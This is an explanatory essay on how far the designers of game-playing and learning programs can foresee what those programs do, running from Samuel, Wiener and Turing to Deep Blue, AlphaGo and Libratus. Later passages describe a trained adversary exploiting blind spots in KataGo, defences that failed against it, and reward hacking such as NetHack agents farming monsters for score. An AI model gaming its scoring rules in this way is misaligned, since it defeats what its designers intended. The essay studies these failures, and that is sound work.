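Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether human understanding would keep up. Burck describes Samuel's view that people can instruct machines to do more only by first understanding more themselves, and so will stay on top. Wiener thought that automatic programming takes away the designer's effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Samuel's view seems to fit the procedure for adjusting weights, which he understood very well, while Wiener's seems to fit the weights that the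 procedure produced. Two decades later, in draft comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". But Samuel was judging how much harm computers had done by 1981, and a machine can surprise its makers without harming anybody.

Wiener's argument also leaves more room for prediction than the popular inference does, because he himself reasons from a machine's design to its behaviour. He says the checkers programs of the day were clumsy at finishing off an opponent because they used the same strategy at every stage of the game, although an almost empty board calls for a different one. He also considers a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, he writes, the machine will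 probably win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival. He predicts this kind of behaviour from the scoring rule alone.

In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964) Wiener returns to Samuel's program and asks whether a creator can "play a significant game with his own creature". Ticktacktoe is trivial for people who know its complete theory, and he says checkers and chess would be just as trivial for an omniscient being. If Samuel had foreseen everything that followed from his instructions, his games against the program would have been trivial too. They were real games because, as Turing had pointed out, a person who learns a fact doesn't immediately see all its consequences.

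### Programs that look for what their authors don't know

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagines a visitor from another planet who hears two descriptions of computers that seem hard to reconcile. The visitor hears that mechanical brains are baffling their creators, and also that computers are slavishly obedient and incapable of innovation.

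Minsky accepts that in a sense computers only follow orders, but people can order them to search for the solution to a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. This requires only a way to check whether a proposed answer is right. The program then tries one answer after another. A complete search is usually far too slow. Minsky puts the number of move choices at about 10^40 in checkers and about 10^120 in chess. Programmers therefore add rules of thumb for where to look first. Some trial and error is still necessary as long as nobody has a complete analysis of the problem.

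Someone who writes such a program can fail to foresee its answer without having thought carelessly. If they could easily have worked out the answer, there would have been little point in writing the program. They can still predict that the answer will pass the check. For example, someone who writes a program to find a factor of a large number can't say which factor it will print, but can be confident that the factor will divide the number exactly.

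Minsky also explains why the effect of adjusting a program's settings can be hard to predict. For difficult problems, a small change to one setting often makes either no difference to performance or a very large one. He calls this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. Even after several small changes have had no effect, a programmer may therefore have little warning that the next will have a large one.

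W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and another pioneer of cybernetics, had asked in a 1952 paper titled "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" whether a machine could show more design than its designer had put into it. An editor's introduction printed with Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) summarises his answer as yes, provided that the machine can use information from its own experience. The machine's full designer is then the person together with the environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* applies the idea to chess. If a programmer lists all the good moves, the machine can play no better than the programmer, but it can play better if it examines more alternatives than the programmer could and remembers which ones succeeded.

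This qualifies Samuel's slogan, because when his program played against other people, some of its input came from them. Samuel had written the rules for learning from opponents, but those rules didn't contain what the program learned.

The 1956 paper considers the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. Ashby replies that selection can happen in two stages. If he chooses Green from two plumbers, he makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. His choice determines which number she will pick, even though he doesn't know the number.

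Ashby had built such a machine, the homeostat. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle, and it kept changing its own internal settings until all four needles were stable at the centre. It could try about 300,000 combinations of settings, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. He says the designer did not foresee in detail which combinations would work. If he had given each combination an equal chance, the one the machine settled on would have had a surprisal of about 18 bits. The needles' return to the centre would have had a surprisal close to zero, because he built the machine to keep changing its settings until they returned there.

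### A simple rule with no evident shortcut

Samuel could not foresee the moves of his program, which ran to thousands of instructions, but the results of much simpler rules can also be hard to foresee. For example, one procedure starts with any whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. It repeats this step until the result is 1.

Starting from 26, the sequence runs 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is ten steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Starting from 28 or 29, it takes eighteen. A reader who knows the rule and has just worked through 26 would probably think 111 steps for 27 very unlikely, and the easiest way to find the number is to calculate the sequence.

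Reasoning still gets somewhere with this rule. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so a halving always comes next. A number that is a power of two goes straight down, which means that 1,024 takes exactly ten steps. There is also a rough argument about the long run. If odd and even results turn up about as often as heads and tails, each tripling is followed by two halvings on average. Each round of three steps then multiplies the number by about 3/4, so sequences should tend to fall. The same argument gives an estimate of the length:

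steps ≈ 3 × ln(n) / ln(4/3)

For both 26 and 27 this comes to about 34, which is much too high for 26 and much too low for 27. The argument predicts the general downward drift but does badly on individual numbers. It also doesn't prove that every starting number eventually reaches 1, which mathematicians tried for decades to prove.

### Limits on general methods

Failing to find a shortcut doesn't show that there is none. But in 1936 Turing proved that one kind of general method cannot exist. Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, which of these will happen. In modern terms, his proof goes like this:

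1. Suppose that a program H always answers correctly.
2. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text.
3. D then does the opposite. If H answers "stops", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the other thing, so H is wrong. No such H can exist.

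In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended the result from whether a program stops to nearly any question about what it computes. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour, such as always returning the square of the input. If some programs have the property and others don't, no general method can decide for every program whether it has it. The squaring example shows why. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then, if M finishes, squares its own input. The new program is a squaring program exactly when M stops, so a method that always recognised squaring programs would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

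These theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but predicting one program doesn't require such a method. Samuel made his program stop looking ahead at twenty moves, so it is easy to prove that it will always finish choosing a move. It chooses from a list of the legal moves, so it will never play an illegal one as long as the list is correct. No general method can decide either property, halting or legality, for all programs.

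The theorems also don't rule out a method that sometimes answers "don't know". Engineers use tools that prove some programs free of certain errors and give up on others, and they can write programs in simple forms that make such proofs easier. The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer without random inputs has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. In principle, we could find out whether it will stop by running it until one of these happens, but real machines usually have too many states for this to be practical. The Manchester computer had 2^165,000.

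The theorems also don't show that human-legible reasoning is worse than other ways of predicting, because they apply to every method, including running the program. Reasoning sometimes does better than running the program. For example, anyone can prove that a program that keeps adding one to a number without checking for a limit will never stop, but they could never be sure of this just by watching it run.

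### Computational irreducibility and weak emergence

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern whether a method can always give an answer. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram asked how much work an answer takes. He called a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less computation than going through its steps.

He studied rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule produces each new row from the last. Under one rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. A formula gives any cell in the millionth row directly, so this process is reducible. Under another, which Wolfram numbered Rule 30, a cell turns black in either of two cases:

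- its left neighbour was black, while the cell itself and its right neighbour were white;
- its left neighbour was white, and at least one of the other two was black.

Starting from a single black cell, Rule 30 produces a central column that looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram took the rule as a leading example of irreducible behaviour.

Even if he is right that the central column is irreducible, some facts about the pattern are easy to predict. It grows by one cell on each side at every step, and both end cells are always black. After a billion steps it will be 2,000,000,001 cells wide. About half the cells in the central column have turned out black, so someone can make a well-calibrated forecast of a distant cell there without knowing its colour.

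Irreducibility makes Wiener's worry about time more exact. If there is no shortcut to working out what a machine will do, a predictor has to do about as much computing as the machine. A faster computer can still finish before the machine does, but a person with a pencil can't unless the particular question has a shortcut.

Bedau's idea of weak emergence applies the same thought to large-scale patterns. A standard example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid where a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into still shapes, blinking shapes and a few that glide away. That number isn't obvious from the rules, and people found it by running the game.

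If they could have found it only by simulation, it is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. This describes only how the answer is first reached, and after one run anyone can predict the next run of the same pattern perfectly. It would also be hard to prove that a particular pattern requires simulation, since somebody may yet find a shorter argument. And we can't tell from Bedau's definition or Wolfram's how many of the questions people ask about real machines are of this type.

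### Surprise as a test of emergence

Two years after Bedau published his definition, *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999) proposed a test that, unlike his definition, considers the observer's surprise. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère work in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software and hardware, and they complain that their colleagues use the word "emergent" too freely. When a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer debugs it. When a group of simulated creatures does so, researchers may record "emergent behavior" without looking for the cause. They quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who asks whether the designer's surprise comes from a shortcoming in the analysis of the parts or from something else. The same doubt applies to the premise that surprised people had reasoned as well as they could.

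Their test has three conditions:

- **Design.** A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts.
- **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system over time, in different terms from the designer's.
- **Surprise.** The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

Ronald and colleagues' test requires the observer to know the design, which improves on most stories about surprising machines because it excludes onlookers. Among their four cases, simulated wasps that place bricks according to a table of local rules pass, because the nests look strikingly like real ones. Langton's ant also passes. It walks on a grid of black and white cells, turning right on white and left on black, and changes the colour of each cell it visits. After a long period of apparent disorder,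 it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends in one direction without end. A robot that follows walls fails, because anyone who knows that its two behaviours are seeking walls and avoiding obstacles can easily work out the rest.

A short argument shows, without running Langton's ant, that it will eventually leave any limited area, though the argument doesn't predict the highway. Suppose the ant stayed within a limited area forever. It would visit some cells endlessly, and eventually it would visit only those. Take the highest of these cells in the rightmost column. The ant no longer visits the cells above it or to its right, so it can enter and leave only from the left or from below. Because the ant makes a quarter turn at every step, it enters any given cell either always horizontally or always vertically. It must therefore always enter this corner cell from the same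 side and turn the same way. But each visit changes the cell's colour, which reverses the next turn, so the ant can't stay in the area forever.

The fourth case shows the test's weakness. In 1987 Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds flock in a lifelike way if each one avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their average heading and moves toward their average position. Ronald and colleagues write that this was a clear case of emergence at the time, but that one could now say it fails the test, because computer animators have used the method so widely that it surprises nobody. They accept that whether behaviour counts as emergent depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

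The simulated birds hadn't changed in the meantime, so the test's result depends partly on the observer. This is a serious objection if emergence is supposed to be a property of the system. By Bedau's definition, flocking that people can derive only by simulation stays emergent however familiar it becomes. Ronald and his colleagues partly answer the objection by asking how quickly the surprise disappears, meaning how hard the observer has to work to connect the rules with the behaviour. Surprise that lasts through years of study is better evidence of a real difficulty than surprise that ends once someone draws a diagram. But familiarity can also end surprise without improving understanding. An animator who has watched many flocks expects the next one but may not be able to explain how the rules produce it.

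In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to produce a robot that picks up litter in offices. In tests, the robot collects 72% of the litter it finds. The engineer can confidently report this figure to the client, but cannot fully explain the robot's strange paths in terms of its sensors and motors. They call this "unsurprising surprise", and compare it to planning your own surprise party. The engineer can predict how much litter the robot will collect by extrapolating from tests, but cannot predict its exact path by human-legible reasoning. Ronald and Sipper add that with experience, perhaps over years, engineers come to understand such a process better, and it becomes less emergent.

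The 1999 test also has a practical weakness, because its four verdicts depend on the authors' statements about whether they felt surprised, and an observer who has already seen the highway can't easily recall what they expected before. Ronald and colleagues suggest that anyone who thinks of emergence as a departure from the observer's model of a system should write down their expectations before running the experiment. The test would then become "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise".

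## Game-playing programs: unforeseen moves and foreseen wins

Samuel's checkers program could beat the man who wrote it, and later programs have beaten the best players in the world at chess, Go and poker. A short argument shows that such programs must sometimes surprise the people they beat. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI, applies it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In steps, it goes like this:

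1. Suppose that a weaker player could always name Deep Blue's next move, whatever the position, without a computer's help.
2. In their own games, they could then work out what Deep Blue would do in their place and do the same.
3. They would therefore play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But they are weaker, so they can't always name its next move.

Anyone who writes a program that plays better than they do cannot foresee all its moves. This principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that he tried something similar and the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter saying, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

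### How much the argument rules out

The argument depends on the word "always". A beginner facing Deep Blue can predict its move with certainty when only one move is legal, and will usually be right when it has just lost its queen and can take one back. A player who could predict 95% of Deep Blue's moves might still lose every game because of the other 5%. So it follows from the argument that some moves will surprise a weaker player, but not how many.

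Exact moves are also hard to predict when the player is weak, so some of the difficulty has nothing to do with the player's strength. Maia, a 2020 chess program trained on millions of amateur games, matches amateurs' moves only about half the time. Standard chess programs, which play far better than any amateur, match them even less often.

Arbital notes that the argument can fail in very simple games, because nobody can outplay a person who already knows the best move in every position. The argument also excludes help from machines. One reader of the entry on Vinge's principle objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all its calculations on paper. This is right in principle, but predicting one of the most famous moves of the match this way would take about 75,000 years for someone who worked through one move a minute without a break. Deep Blue spent 199 seconds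 on that move, and Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, gives its average speed as 200 million moves a second.

### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, asks what a weak chess player can mean by believing that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. He points out that when predicting a move, such a player can only look for the best one they can find, so they will make the same guess for both men. The belief does affect their forecast of the result, because they expect a game between the two to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

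He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict each turn but can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. To do so, the passenger only needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the way.

Yudkowsky calls this a remarkable situation. A commenter on the essay replied that it is ordinary, citing a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature. The commenter is right that the pattern doesn't require intelligence, only a system that keeps correcting for whatever happens. The example also suggests that such forecasts fail when the system can't correct enough, as when the night is too cold for the heater to keep the room at 20°C.

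Chess ratings predict results without using any knowledge of the moves. The standard formula for the expected score of a player rated d points above an opponent, with a draw counting as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a 200-point lead, the formula gives 0.76, close to the 75% that Hoekenga reports. She puts Kasparov's highest rating at 2851 and the median American tournament player at about 1200. The formula predicts that the median player would score about one point in 13,400 games against him, though the two ratings come from different lists and nobody has tested the formula on a gap that large. The formula extrapolates from past results without any human-legible reasoning about how Kasparov plays, but it forecasts the winner very well.

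### A player that surprises just as often and loses

In 2008, Yudkowsky also described an imaginary chess player that surprises its opponent as often as Kasparov does but plays far worse. Arbital's version uses Deep Blue. On every turn, you write down the probability that Deep Blue will choose each legal move. Assume that your probabilities are well calibrated, which takes no skill, because giving each of 20 legal moves 5% guarantees it. A computer player, which Arbital calls RandomBlue, then draws its move at random using your probabilities.

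Deep Blue and RandomBlue both make the moves you gave a 10% chance one time in ten, and the same holds for every other probability you assigned. Over many games, their moves therefore have the same average surprisal. If you gave each of 20 moves a 5% chance, the average surprisal would be 4.3 bits per move for both players.

But suppose that on every turn you assign a total probability of 5% to moves that look like blunders to you. Over 40 turns, RandomBlue has a 1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87% chance of playing at least one such move, which will usually be a real blunder. Deep Blue plays apparent blunders just as often, but usually for a reason you missed. RandomBlue is even weaker than you, because you always play the best move you can see and it plays that move only some of the time.

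A move you thought very unlikely should therefore make you expect to lose sooner if Deep Blue played it, but to win sooner if RandomBlue did. A surprising move is evidence of skill only if you already have reason to think that the player chooses well.

Identical forecasts of each move can go with different forecasts of the result, because nobody can follow the probabilities through every possible line of play in chess. If you could, they would determine how likely each result was. Since you can't, your beliefs about the result have to come partly from somewhere else. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay contrasts Kasparov with a ball falling through a simplified pinball machine. The chances of the ball bouncing left or right at each point are enough to work out where it will land, but with Kasparov you also need to know that he is trying to win.

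### What Yampolskiy's proof leaves open

Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict a superintelligent system is the same argument with "smarter than any person" in place of "better at chess". It omits Arbital's condition about machine aid, which it needs because a person with a copy of the system and enough time could predict its decisions by running the copy, without becoming any smarter. The person and the copy together are as smart as the system, but this is consistent with the definition, which only says that the system is smarter than any person.

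The proof also applies only to a predictor who is right about every decision. You can probably predict correctly that a superintelligent system will answer "4" when someone sincerely asks it for 2 + 2, without matching its intelligence.

Yampolskiy concludes only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the system's specific actions, and he allows that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. His literature survey includes Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some computationally irreducible processes are predictable when described more coarsely.

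He is less careful when he suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. RandomBlue is a counterexample, since it surprises you as much as Deep Blue does without being smarter than you. Surprise also can't keep growing as opponents improve. In a position with 20 legal moves, a predictor who assigns each move a 5% probability will record 4.3 bits of surprise however strong the opponent is.

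The proof alone doesn't establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, because someone can rule out a harmful kind of behaviour without being able to name each action. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board, because it has no arm. Simple facts like this about a design may be much harder to find for a system that can act in many ways, but that depends on the particular system, which the proof doesn't cover.

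### Deep Blue's bug

Kasparov played Deep Blue in New York in May 1997, a year after beating an earlier version 4–2. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* reports that expert commentators unanimously predicted an easy win for him. He won the first game, drew three, and lost the second and sixth, so the experts were wrong even about who would win.

One popular account of why Kasparov lost involves a bug. On its 44th move in the first game, Deep Blue made a rook move that lost immediately. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an online discussion among chess programmers, Hyatt at first dismissed the idea that the program had picked a random move. He withdrew this when another member quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's designers. Hsu writes that Deep Blue had intended a different rook move, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug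 made it play the losing one. The bug, which involved how the program handled its time limits, had troubled the team for over a month and had made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training match. A member of the team fixed it that night.

The designers therefore knew that Deep Blue might make a senseless move, though they couldn't predict when. On the turn when it did, it played much as RandomBlue would.

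The statistician Nate Silver made the bug famous in a book and a later film. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) quotes Silver's view that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". On this account, Kasparov assumed that the machine had looked further ahead than any person could and had found that the normal move lost too. If so, he reasoned as Arbital recommends for a strong opponent, but he was wrong because he did not consider a malfunction.

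There is good evidence that the bug occurred, since Hsu describes it and Silver heard about it from another of the designers, Murray Campbell. The evidence that it affected Kasparov is weaker. Hoekenga reports that Kasparov said after the first game that the computer had played just as he expected. Hyatt had never seen Kasparov say that the rook move troubled him, and continued to call that part of the story speculation.

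Some retellings also attribute the wrong move to the bug. In a 2012 article, Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan on an "incredibly refined move" that defended while ahead and cut out any countermoves, and says this move came from the bug. But Deep Blue wasn't ahead when it made the rook move. Seirawan's description fits a bishop move from the second game, and that move has a quite different explanation in the records.

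### Deep Blue's bishop move

In the second game, Kasparov offered a pawn. Hoekenga explains that chess programs usually took unprotected pieces straight away, so Kasparov expected Deep Blue to take the pawn and give him time to recover. This was a sensible prediction about how such programs behaved. The grandmaster John Nunn, whose 1997 notes Friedel reprints, wrote that most computers went for the material "without hesitation" in this position. Deep Blue instead exchanged pawns on move 36 and placed its bishop in the centre on move 37, which ended Kasparov's last chance of counterplay. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes Kasparov as writing after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

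Hyatt posted Deep Blue's log for move 37. For most of its search, the program rated a queen move that attacked Black's pawns highest. When it searched one level deeper, the queen move's score fell from 55 to 32, and the bishop move took first place with 37. Hyatt gave the same position to his program, Crafty, which made the same switch within half a minute on more modern hardware. He concluded that Kasparov was wrong to believe that the queen move won a pawn. The log doesn't cover move 36, and Nunn had wondered whether that move came from very deep analysis or some subtle programming.

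Kasparov was surprised because he reasoned from chess programs in general and knew little about this one. According to EBSCO, most commentators undervalued the machine's improved chip and the chess knowledge that IBM's team had added to its scoring of positions. The team knew about both. Kasparov asked for printouts of the program's analysis, but IBM refused to provide them until the match was over. Even then, Hoekenga writes, he complained that the logs listed the lines the computer had considered but not its reasons for choosing one.

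By the end of the second game, Kasparov may have been overestimating Deep Blue. He resigned, and the next day people following the match online showed that he could have drawn. In his notes, Nunn marks Deep Blue's 44th move as a mistake that allowed the draw.

### Move 37

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, quotes an interview with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research and was in Seoul for the match. Silver says that players learn from a very young age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players were so shocked that they thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made an error, and one commentator on the English broadcast thought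 the move was a mistake.

Tapson's article left open whether the designers were surprised too. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo and watched from DeepMind's London office, says they were. His colleague Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology behind the program, was explaining the game to the room. Baker was taken aback and paused, then said he would not expect to see the move in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. Lanctot says he didn't grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw the public reaction. He wrote this account for the 2026 collection, so ten years of retelling may have affected his memory.

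AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move, which equals 13.3 bits of surprise. Someone who knew nothing about Go and gave each of the about 325 empty points the same chance would have had only 8.3 bits of surprise, so for this move, knowledge of how people play was a worse guide to AlphaGo than a uniform guess.

AlphaGo's design explains why it broke with human convention. After learning from expert games, it trained further, and both this later training and its search favoured moves that led to wins. From this, someone could have predicted that it would sometimes depart from convention, though not where or when. Silver takes this view in the interview, saying that it "should come as no surprise" when such systems discover things unknown to people. He said so four years after the match, so hindsight may have influenced the remark. Probably only a second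 copy of AlphaGo could have predicted the move itself well.

### AlphaGo's loss in game 4

Yudkowsky (2016) wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. Professionals had judged the early positions even or slightly in Lee's favour, and thought AlphaGo took the lead only later. Yudkowsky suggests that they may have misread the board. AlphaGo's goal was to win, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so it would not build a visible lead if a quieter move made winning slightly more likely. Anyone who knew the goal could have predicted this kind of behaviour, even if they could not choose good moves themselves.

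Yudkowsky wrote that if you think the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that you misjudged X or Y, not that AlphaGo made an inferior move. He commented "Ha ha" on the professionals who thought they had seen mistakes.

Lee won the fourth game. His 78th move, a stone wedged between two of AlphaGo's, was another to which AlphaGo assigned about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo went wrong on move 79. The program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% then, and the estimate dropped only around move 87. After that, it made a series of moves that spectators correctly judged to be pointless.

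Yudkowsky added notes to the commentary, saying that the loss had surprised him and at least partly invalidated what he had written. He now thought that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its apparently stupid moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He used the name "Kasparov Window" for the stage when a machine is in some ways better than any person but still has flaws that a person can learn to exploit, and said this stage might last longer than he had thought. He kept his original claim for chess, where programs had left this stage years earlier.

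His earlier rule for interpreting a surprise worked for Move 37, but it would have misled people in the fourth game, as it may have misled Kasparov about the rook. Anyone interpreting a strong program's odd move has to weigh how often the program looks further ahead than they do against how often it malfunctions. In 2016, nobody outside DeepMind had more than a few games to estimate either frequency from.

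### Libratus's overbets

Poker differs from chess and Go because the players can't see each other's cards, and a good player has to be partly unpredictable. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em over 120,000 hands in January 2017. It won even though, at the end of each day, the researchers gave the professionals a record of every hand it had held. A player ordinarily sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands, Brown explains in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote.

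Brown says the result shocked the poker community, because an earlier program had lost to professionals in 2015 and people had concluded from that one competition that machines were far from being a threat. Libratus's play also surprised them. With $100 in the pot, a human player would normally bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Opponents with the second-best possible hand would sit for five minutes wondering whether it was bluffing.

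Some arithmetic shows why such bets can work. Suppose the pot holds P, one player bets B, and the opponent's hand can beat only a bluff. Calling wins P + B against a bluff and loses B otherwise. If a fraction x of the bets are bluffs, the caller breaks even when

x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, or x = B / (P + 2B).

For a bet into a pot of $100, x is one third if the bet is $100 and 49.8% if it is $10,000. Almost half of the larger bets can therefore be bluffs without giving the opponent a profitable reason to call. The larger bet only makes sense with the right mixture of very strong hands and bluffs, because opponents can easily exploit a player who makes it only with strong hands or only as a bluff.

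People could have worked this out in 2016. Brown says that top players had long ignored the tactic because they associated it with weak players, who bet everything for no reason. The top players had followed a convention instead of thinking the tactic through, so their surprise is poor evidence that people couldn't have foreseen large bets from a program that looks for the most profitable strategy.

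The exact bet was unpredictable for another reason. A program like Libratus chooses among its actions at random, with probabilities set so that opponents gain little even from knowing them. As with Turing's number program, the designers made the output unpredictable on purpose.

### What people learned from the programs

If people soon learn to make a program's surprising moves themselves, their surprise came at least partly from a lack of examples. Silver says that players now accept a shoulder hit on the fifth line as a reasonable move. He also says that during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Top players later studied and adopted these new sequences.

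In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and three colleagues measured how superhuman Go programs affected human play. They took 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 and used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's preferred move. This required simulating 58 billion game patterns. Human moves improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier new moves.

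The study shows that professionals benefited, but it can't fully separate understanding from memory, because a player can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they are good. The increase in new moves suggests that players did more than copy old games, though they may have learned some of them by practising with the programs at home.

Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested understanding more directly in work they first released in 2023. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing itself. Their method had several steps:

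- They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.
- They kept the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.
- They discarded those that they could easily reconstruct from the patterns found in human games, which left concepts likely to be new to people.
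- They gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then showed them AlphaZero's solutions to a set of puzzles, and finally tested them on new puzzles based on the same concepts.

A grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the test measured how well the grandmasters could predict a stronger player's exact moves. All four scored higher in the last round than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points, though they saw only AlphaZero's moves and received no explanation in words. Each round had only about a dozen puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more puzzle solved. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or chance.

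This result is compatible with the stronger-player argument, which is only that people can't predict every move a program makes while they are weaker players than it is. People who learn to predict more of a program's moves also become better players, as the grandmasters may have done.

Sometimes people understand a program's strategy and still don't use it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues about Diplodocus, a program for a version of the game where players can't talk. When Diplodocus played Germany, usually a land power, it built mainly fleets, left its western border weak and relied on France not to attack. Zijlstra can explain why this worked and suspects it would improve his average result. He has adopted a milder version but not the full opening, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

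Newer programs may be easier to learn from. Dharna and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ma and others on models that justify their actions in English. A justification that helps a player learn could still be a poor description of how the program chose the move.

### When the foreseen win doesn't happen

By 2022, the strongest Go programs played far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed how to falsify the prediction, which almost anyone would have made, that these programs would beat an amateur. They used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a leading free Go program. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

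Human amateurs could beat the opponent at Go. It got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo's estimates showed no danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help. The method also worked against other top Go programs.

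Amateurs beat the trained opponent, the trained opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs who don't know the trick. A rating system gives each player a single number, so it must get at least one of these results wrong. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was a good guide to its next game against one of them, but a bad guide to a game against an opponent trained to exploit it. In that sense, the Kasparov Window was still open for Go six years after AlphaGo's loss.

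The researchers had expected to find something like this. Others had already shown that tiny changes to a picture could fool otherwise very accurate image-recognition networks, and Gleave had earlier trained opponents that beat simulated athletes by behaving strangely. The team reasoned from these cases that a superhuman Go program might have similar weaknesses, but they needed a great deal of computing to find a particular one.

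In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already trained it on the kind of positions the attack used, but a newly trained attacker still won 91% of its games. New attackers won 81% of games against a version trained for nine rounds against successive attackers, and 78% against a version with a different network design, a vision transformer. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but none reliably withstood an attacker trained specifically against it.

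## Learning systems that exploit their scoring rules

In chess and Go, designers can train a program to maximise what they want, which is winning. For most other tasks, they have to use a substitute. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back up, which happens so rarely that a program rewarded only for winning would learn nothing. Designers therefore usually train programs on the game's running score, which also rises when the player kills monsters or collects gold. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

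Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It doesn't require a malfunction. Reinforcement learning makes actions that scored well more likely. Digital evolution makes randomly changed copies of programs or designs and keeps the ones that score best. Neither procedure has any information about what the designers meant beyond the score and the setting. If an unintended behaviour scores higher than the intended one, and a series of small improvements leads to it, training will tend to produce it.

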